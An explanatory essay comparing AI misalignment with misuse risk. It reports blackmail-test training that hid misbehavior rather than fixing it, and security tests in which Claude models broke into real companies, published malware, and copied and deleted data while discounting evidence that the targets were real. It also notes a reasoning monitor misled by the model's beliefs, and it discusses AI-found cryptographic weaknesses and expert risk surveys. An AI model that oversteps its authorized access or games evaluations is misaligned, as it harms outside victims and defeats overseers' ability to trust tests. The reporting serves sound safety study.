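Training on close copies of the test improved the test score, but a separate automated audit found no reduction in misbehavior. Anthropic had used this kind of training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed people, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Training of this kind can therefore stop a test from detecting misbehavior that continues elsewhere.

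Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail to a gap in the earlier training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which Claude had no tools. When Claude had tools and faced a dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned from writing about AI, including a lot of science fiction. Two findings fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent when they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs.

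These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, but they cover three kinds of misdeed in invented settings and mostly come from small and medium-sized models. The researchers say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

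The two accounts are compatible. Some training carries over to new situations and some doesn't, and developers find out which by testing. Testing works for blackmail in a fictional company, but it would work much less well for a situation in which an AI really could take over, because nobody can safely create that situation to see what happens.

### Break-ins during security tests

Four other cases had real victims. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability by asking it to steal secret information from a fictional target. According to the instructions in these four tests, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error by an outside testing partner had given it access. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, as is normal in such tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of what followed.

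| Model | Outcome | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The most worrying case: the model ignored strong evidence that it was dealing with real systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | It knew the company was real, but assumed without checking that it was a permitted target |
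| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real | It had misread the evidence, and stopping may have been luck |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to abandon the task | Probably no worse than the others, on a preliminary look |

Anthropic's view of these events became harsher. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported the first three incidents and called them closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. It blamed "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to finish the task even if someone could get hurt.

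The change of mind rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the recorded run and altered what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, which suggests that the model could recognize the signs but discounted them when it had a task to finish.

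The three incidents reported in July involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic had reviewed. The rate was low mostly because models seldom had both open internet access and a task they couldn't complete legitimately. When Anthropic built a simulated replica of the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Before doing so, they always wrote that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the replica can't show what they would have done to a real company.

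Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. But its tests before release had not revealed the problem. One of its monitoring systems, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that nothing was real also misled the monitor. Another kind of monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior in Anthropic's tests.

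Other testers have had similar trouble. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI said the next month it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an August report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that Mythos 5 again took unauthorized actions on the live internet. This time the testers had given it access on purpose, so a configuration error can't explain its actions.

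MIRI argues that an AI able to finish long, difficult projects must keep going when it meets obstacles. The incidents support that claim, since the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and the failures came largely from persistence. They don't support its claim about AI acquiring aims of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide anything and no cooperation between copies, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. People had also ordered a cyberattack, switched off the safeguards and left access open. That doesn't excuse the AI's behaviour, just as a security drill wouldn't excuse an employee who robbed the wrong house despite good evidence of the mistake.

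### Codebreaking on request

In the 2026 cryptography research, by contrast, the models did what the researchers wanted. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break most of the signatures now in use. It had reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review.

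Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography worked with Claude Mythos Preview on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. In about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that cut the scheme's effective key strength about in half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

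Nobody lost any data, because nobody was using HAWK yet, and the larger versions are still impractical to attack. Anthropic told the designers in June, before publishing anything. They could have restored the security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's whole appeal was that it was more efficient than the alternatives, as the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains. The designers withdrew HAWK in July, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

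The blog's writer was most struck by how ordinary the attack was. It applied tools that specialists already knew more thoroughly than before, and required no new mathematics. Dangerous discoveries may therefore not stay rare, since they don't always take genius and anyone with $100,000 and a comparable model could pay for equally thorough work.

In a second project, the ambition also came from a person. A researcher asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first replied that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher sent a handful of short messages telling it to aim higher, and after several days Claude had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use. Two people then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

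Anthropic published those results, but AI companies kept other findings secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling American officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it isn't clear that all of them did.

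According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted any further research confined to a small team in close contact with the agency. By 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this.

The NSA had already issued a public warning on 2 December. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA joined two other agencies in saying that AI's recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Both statements can be true because intelligence services already collect encrypted data they can't read, hoping to decrypt it later, so a method that arrives in five years would expose secrets sent today.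 HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

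Nothing in these accounts suggests that a model disobeyed anyone. A perfectly aligned model would have found the same flaws, perhaps sooner. This is the kind of case Nielsen has in mind when he says that understanding and danger come together. Two companies reached such results separately within months, which supports his view that one developer's restraint achieves little. It also supports Goldwasser's position, because if others will find the flaws anyway, defenders are better off knowing first.

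The case went well in several respects. The first people known to have found the weaknesses reported them, and governments responded within months. The request to pause needed no treaty or new law, because only about three companies were involved. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. That is much more control than the public laws provide, but it happens in secret, and outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

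Replacing the encryption is slower. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that an executive order had already brought the American government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. If a hostile group worked out a usable attack in 2028, an agency that switched at the 2030 deadline would be exposed for two years. As with the disinfecting lamps, faster laboratory work doesn't speed up installation.

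Defenders were also lucky that AI found these flaws when new standards were already available to adopt. Those standards exist only because cryptographers spent almost a decade preparing for a different danger, quantum computers. Ten years earlier, defenders would have had nothing to switch to. In a separate result, Anthropic found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, and said it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Experts who reviewed the work told *Fortune* that a practical attack was still very far off.

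Even a complete failure of today's encryption would fall well short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, unless it led to something worse, such as an attack on power grids. The case therefore shows obedient AI producing dangerous knowledge, but not knowledge that could end a civilization.

### Help for novices and propagandists

The more frightening possibility is that AI makes an amateur competent, as with Nielsen's cultist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks relevant to work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet.

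The AI made no clear difference. In the group that had it, 5.2 per cent completed the central series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it. Only about nine people completed the series in all, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate from the combined results was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

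This is evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist, and it's stronger than a written test would be because people had to do the physical work. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It also doesn't cover people with some training, and Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists.

People have already used AI for harmful purposes such as propaganda. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Some of the claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists,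 and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

ChatGPT did what its users asked in these campaigns, though OpenAI forbids such uses. The campaigns succeeded where operators combined AI with older methods such as front organizations and false names, so it's hard to say how much AI added to the damage. The report also comes from OpenAI, whose product the operators used. It can only describe campaigns that OpenAI noticed, and OpenAI would have no evidence of one run on a downloaded model.

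### Groups of well-behaved agents

A group of AI agents can also cause harm when each agent would behave acceptably alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. The teams had a worse safety record, and they traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which also happens when each bystander assumes that someone else has called an ambulance. Agents in teams checked for problems less often and were more likely to ignore the problems they found or pass them on.

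Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticize one another's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Accident investigators have given human organizations similar advice for decades. The result makes this problem look manageable, at least in a firm that controls the whole team and can assign responsibilities.

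If everyone has their own agent, no single firm controls the world. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users shared a limited resource. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

An example with invented numbers shows how loyalty can produce this. Ten people fish in the same lake, and each has an agent that decides how much to catch. An extra netful earns the agent's owner £100 but depletes the lake, which costs each of the ten people £20 in later catches. The owner gains £80, so a loyal agent takes the extra fish. If all ten agents do this, each owner earns £100 and loses £200. A single agent working for all ten people would leave the fish alone.

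Each agent in the example is perfectly aligned with its owner, so making it more loyal wouldn't help. An agreement that the agents could enforce would help. So would an owner telling her agent to consider the neighbours' interests, though she would lose money if the others didn't do the same. The example is a small-scale case of Bostrom's Type 2b. Using one agent for everybody is another remedy, but it has the familiar drawback that whoever controls the agent controls the lake.

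The simulations differ greatly from real fisheries or arms races, where people can change the rules, shame one another or go to court. They are still evidence against the assumption that a world full of aligned assistants will solve its collective problems by itself.

### Mediation and persuasion

The prospects for the interval would be better if AI helped people agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether it could in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using a system they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members ranked and criticized the drafts, and the AI revised the top-ranked draft in response.

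More than 5,000 people took part in the project. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and they rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process. The successful statements gave weight to the minority's objections rather than just repeating the majority's view. A virtual citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population produced similar results.

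A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were other participants with no professional training. The AI's larger advantage is that it can mediate for thousands of groups at once. In the race between coordination and invention, this would raise m, the factor by which AI speeds up coordination, though it is unclear by how much. The participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. The test-ban negotiators already knew what the other side thought about inspections, and they disagreed because each side feared what the other would do with an advantage.

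An AI that can find words people will accept can also use that skill to change their minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

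Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it which strategy to use made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Using a larger model had less effect, as did tailoring the message to the individual, which many people had feared most. The models persuaded mainly by producing a lot of information quickly. The changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

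The participants had agreed to these conversations as part of an experiment, while an ordinary voter who dislikes a chatbot's politics can close the window. Still, the results bear on two of the political dangers that would remain even if AI were aligned. This persuasion doesn't require the most advanced model, so a government or party could get much of the effect from a cheaper one it had trained itself. And a model that misleads voters because its owner trained it to win arguments is working as its owner intended. Christiano's fear that AI could talk a society into contentment involves far stronger persuasion, lasting for years, which no experiment has tested.

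The same government could use an AI mediator to draft a compromise on water rights and a persuasive model to defend its war. Whether the interval leaves politics wiser depends largely on who chooses the system and whether the people talking to it can tell if it is meant to mediate or to persuade.

### From these systems to far stronger ones

Counts of known cases on each side are a poor guide to future risk, because developers look for the two kinds of harm in very different ways. Anthropic could search 481 million of its own records for models that had accessed systems they shouldn't have, but no comparable search would find a user who got the help he wanted and did the damage elsewhere. The cryptographic weaknesses stayed secret for months because publishing them would have been dangerous. The list of disobedient models may be long partly because developers are better at noticing disobedience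 than misuse.

Trends are also hard to extend to later models. In the replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the rate of harmful behavior fell from about 80 per cent to about 30 per cent in newer models. If each harmful action by a later model did ten times as much damage, the expected harm would be almost four times as great even at the lower rate. If the rate fell to 1 per cent, the expected harm would be about an eighth of what it was, even with the tenfold increase in damage. Whether disobedience becomes more dangerous therefore depends on whether alignment training reduces the rate of harmful behavior faster than growing capability increases the damage. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on much more capable models.

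Tests may also become less informative. A model that can tell a test from real life could behave well only in tests, and the newer models in the replica already remarked, correctly, that nothing around them was real. Tests could instead overstate the danger, since a model may do in an obvious simulation what it would refuse to do to a real company.

The harm a model can do by obeying its users depends on capability in a simpler way, because the model doesn't have to develop hidden aims and people who want to misuse AI already exist. A model that found the flaws in HAWK for a researcher could have found them for a thief, and a better model will find more. But the damage also depends on defences, on how many people can use the model, and on whether its developer has trained it to refuse. As the biology trial suggests, an answer from a model may not be enough to produce a result in a laboratory.

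MIRI can accept all of this evidence and still expect disobedience to determine the outcome, because it thinks the fatal failure will come from systems that can defeat humanity, and no such system has been available to study. Nielsen can also accept it without changing his view, because no one has yet found a recipe for ruin that a small group could follow. Current systems show that AI can cause harm both by disobeying and by obeying, but they give no reliable way to tell which will be the larger danger once systems are much more powerful than the people testing them.

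## What experts estimate

Researchers often sum up their fears about AI as a single probability of doom, or "p(doom)". Readers can't tell from that number whether the danger would remain once alignment was solved. Suppose two people both say 20 per cent. One thinks misaligned AI might take over and that little else is very dangerous. The other fears that obedient AI might help somebody start a ruinous war. Solving alignment would reduce the first person's estimate to almost nothing but hardly change the second person's.

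Lists of these numbers also mix different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates under the heading of extinction risk, from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though it notes that people define "doom" differently. It gives Christiano 46 per cent, but that estimate covered every way of permanently spoiling the future. He put the chance that most people would die at 20 per cent.

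### Christiano's two estimates

Christiano published that breakdown in 2023. It covers the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that people built takes over | 15% |
| That AI doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI that does | 7% |
| Most people die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
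| People spoil the future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or driving themselves crazy | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

AI takeover makes up slightly less than half of the total. Christiano thought there was a good chance that AI would speed up change so much that something else would soon kill people. He wouldn't call that dying "from AI", but he wasn't sure the distinction would comfort most people.

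His 2019 estimate, that alignment failure made the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation, looks far more optimistic than 46 per cent mostly because he was counting something different. He told AI Impacts that he was "not including all AI risk", only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. The closest match in the 2023 table is therefore the first line, at 15 per cent. The second line doesn't belong in the comparison, because he had said that if an aligned AI builds a hostile successor, the fault is that AI's own. He was also estimating lost value in 2019, rather than the chance of a takeover. Since he thinks a takeover might not be objectively terrible, a 15 per cent chance of one could reduce the future's expected value by less than 15 per cent. He may also have become more worried between the two estimates.

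The table allows a rough calculation that Christiano didn't make. In 85 of 100 possible futures, AI that people built doesn't take over, but something else goes permanently wrong in 31 of those 85, or 36 per cent. If researchers could rule out takeover by AI that people built, and the additional futures without it were as dangerous as the other 85, the total risk would fall only from 46 to 36 per cent. Ruling out takeover by later AI as well would lower it to 31 per cent.

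Christiano said to treat his estimates as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. Only the first estimate had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring to any of them. Still, alignment would be nearly the whole problem only if his other estimates were far too high.

The calculation also makes alignment work look less valuable than it is, because the 15 per cent estimate already assumes that people will try hard to prevent a takeover. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if nobody made any effort. A low estimate for misalignment can therefore reflect confidence in the people working to prevent it.

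### Other breakdowns

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander divides the danger in a similar way. He starts from a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30 per cent chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80 per cent is 24 per cent, so his total is 44 per cent.

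| | AI takeover or loss of control | Other permanent losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2023) | 22% | 24% | 46% |
| Alexander (2026) | 20% | 24% | 44% |
| A reader of Christiano's breakdown | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| Andrew Critch (2024), extinction only | 35% | 50% | 85% |

The estimates in the first two rows nearly agree partly because of how the outcomes were grouped. Alexander's second group includes partly misaligned AI, as well as an engineered plague, nuclear war and AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values. Like Christiano, he thinks the first number depends heavily on effort, and he would raise it from 20 to 50 per cent if companies took only the precautions that ordinary business incentives encourage.

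Alexander also differs from Christiano about the order of events. He expects AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge work to arrive some time before the point of no return. He gives even odds that the gap is longer than ten years and a one in four chance that it is longer than fifty. Countries losing the race might be tempted to attack the leader during that time. Some of the dangers that alignment doesn't remove could therefore come before any AI can take over.

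The reader in the third row left 33 per cent for outcomes that fit none of his categories. He doubted the other dangers because he thinks the world is robust and would take active effort to derail. Christiano agreed that the world is fairly robust against extinction, but not against failures that nothing would correct, such as a society growing content with worse values.

Another reader suggested that the danger of humanity going crazy must be badly neglected if it is anywhere near as likely as a takeover. The reply was that people can do less about it now, because it would come later, when they would already have a great deal of help from superhuman AI. Even someone who accepts Christiano's numbers therefore has a reason to work on alignment first.

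Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, from October 2024, he gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in most fields, before the end of 2029. He gave a 35 per cent chance of human extinction through loss of control, and a 50 per cent chance of extinction because companies had gradually automated every industry a non-human economy needs. In the second case, pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict would kill people, and the last survivors would probably die between 2040 and 2050.

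He explained in a reply to a reader that he counts a death under the second heading only if no loss of control came first, so the two figures can be added. Another version, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, implies 55 per cent instead of 50. It also addresses when the dangers might come, since he thinks that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely reason.

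Critch's larger number is for the extreme form of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Davidson thought power was much more likely to end up with a few people. He and Critch differ mainly over whether the owners of an automated economy would keep control of it. Neither has data on this, because no economy has ever run without people.

### Surveys that separate the causes

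Surveys reach more people, but their results can depend as much on the wording as on the respondents' opinions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, about 15 per cent of those invited, and gave randomly chosen groups different versions of one question. The median estimate was 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10 per cent for the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

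In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organizations, asking them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of different causes. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports median estimates of between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of five scenarios, including war and deliberate misuse, and 20 per cent for something not on the list. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the same group's median for any AI catastrophe as about 10 per cent, which implies a chance of roughly 1 per cent each for catastrophe through war and through misuse. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped, and the respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT. Even so, specialists in a field that developed around concern about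 misaligned AI judged no scenario clearly more likely than the others.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent breakdown of AI risk by cause. In late 2025, the researchers surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. After each round, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if nobody took new precautions and then if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

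| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These experts didn't regard misalignment as the main danger of the next five years, with or without precautions. When each expert chose three main concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 27 per cent, and power centralization came second. Misalignment wasn't among the top five.

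These figures don't show how much risk would remain if alignment were solved, though. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so solving alignment would lower that estimate by an unknown amount. "Power centralization" covers unfair sharing of AI's benefits as well as dictatorship. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different people may have rated weapons and misalignment. The confidence intervals are also wide, and the one for power centralization runs from 12 to 25 per cent.

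"Catastrophe" also meant something much milder here than it does to Christiano. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy, so a very expensive computer failure could qualify. This broad definition helps explain why the experts gave even false information a 13 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

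### Forecasts that separate the dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a round held in May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The panel answered for two possible worlds, one in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

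| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The timing in the second row is more informative than the totals. That row assumes very powerful AI exists by 2030, yet the experts place about half of the century's danger after 2050. If they were mainly worried about the first such systems turning on people, they would presumably place most of the danger in the years just after 2030. Their answers fit a state risk better than a transition risk. This evidence is only suggestive, because the estimate of about half comes from crudely subtracting one median from another, and because a takeover might take decades if people gave AI power slowly.

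The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all the risk of a catastrophe this size to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Some forecasters could hardly imagine a disaster in which AI played no part, while others treated the remaining dangers as largely separate from AI. Forecasters didn't have to say whether the AI would be acting against anyone's instructions, so one might count an engineered plague as an AI catastrophe and another might not.

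The five-year estimates from Saeri and colleagues look high compared with the same panel's forecasts. The panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16 per cent chance of such an event by 2031, from all causes. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher chance to harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone, by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths rather than 50. Their threshold included intangible harms, and their figures are means, which a few very worried people can pull upwards. Even so, the gap is too large to treat either set of numbers as a measurement.

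The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an earlier project that tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk. In it, 22 participants discussed the risk with people on the other side. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

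That project counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It wouldn't count a permanent dictatorship with a healthy economy or an AI takeover that left people comfortable. The institute had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had happened. The losses that could most obviously still occur with aligned AI are therefore among the hardest to forecast, and surveys that need clear criteria will tend to leave them out.

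### Forecasts about politics

The 2026 panel also answered two questions about how well governments would be able to handle a later danger. China and Russia are the only countries among the ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes as authoritarian, and the median expert expected little change by 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, however, experts gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight would also be classed as authoritarian. Their reasons included better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression, all of which work best when the AI is obedient.

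The panel was more hopeful about regulation. The median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models were already public. If the administration has since pulled back unreleased models, as VandeHei reported, something very close to the forecast event happened within months.

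Stopping one release is far easier than the coordination Christiano had in mind. Alexander estimates that if the United States decided today to seek a pause in AI development and approached China, there would be a 15 per cent chance of the talks producing a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most AI safety specialists. This is compatible with Christiano's figure of one half or more, because he allowed the whole interval for coordination and aligned AI to help. Christiano's figure is much harder to check, however.

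### Who answers, and how good their forecasts are

People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, attend meetings about them and fill in questionnaires. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median estimate was about 50 per cent, compared with the researchers' 5 per cent. The wording differed slightly and AI had improved in the meantime, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

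Who is surveyed can also affect which danger looks largest. In February 2026, 59 invitees to a private meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Nearly three-quarters wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned slightly towards fewer for work on misaligned AI. A critic pointed out that the organizers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos for the meeting had argued for this priority. The question was also about extra resources, so someone could think misalignment the greater danger but believe it already gets enough attention.

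The 2023 survey of AI researchers is less vulnerable to self-selection. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) reports that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. The result therefore didn't come from worried specialists answering in unusual numbers. But someone who has hardly thought about a question may write "5 per cent" to mean "unlikely".

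The other way to choose whom to believe is by skill at forecasting. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median specialist gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, and a correct prediction of extinction could never count towards one because no one would be left to score it.

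Short-term questions about AI offer some check on the forecasters, and so far they suggest that the forecasters underestimate progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR reported 3.1 hours for an existing model. The same experts put the arrival of AGI at 2050, if it comes this century. Anyone who finds that too late has reason to give more weight to the panel's forecasts for a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI is five times as likely to have killed a tenth of humanity by 2050.
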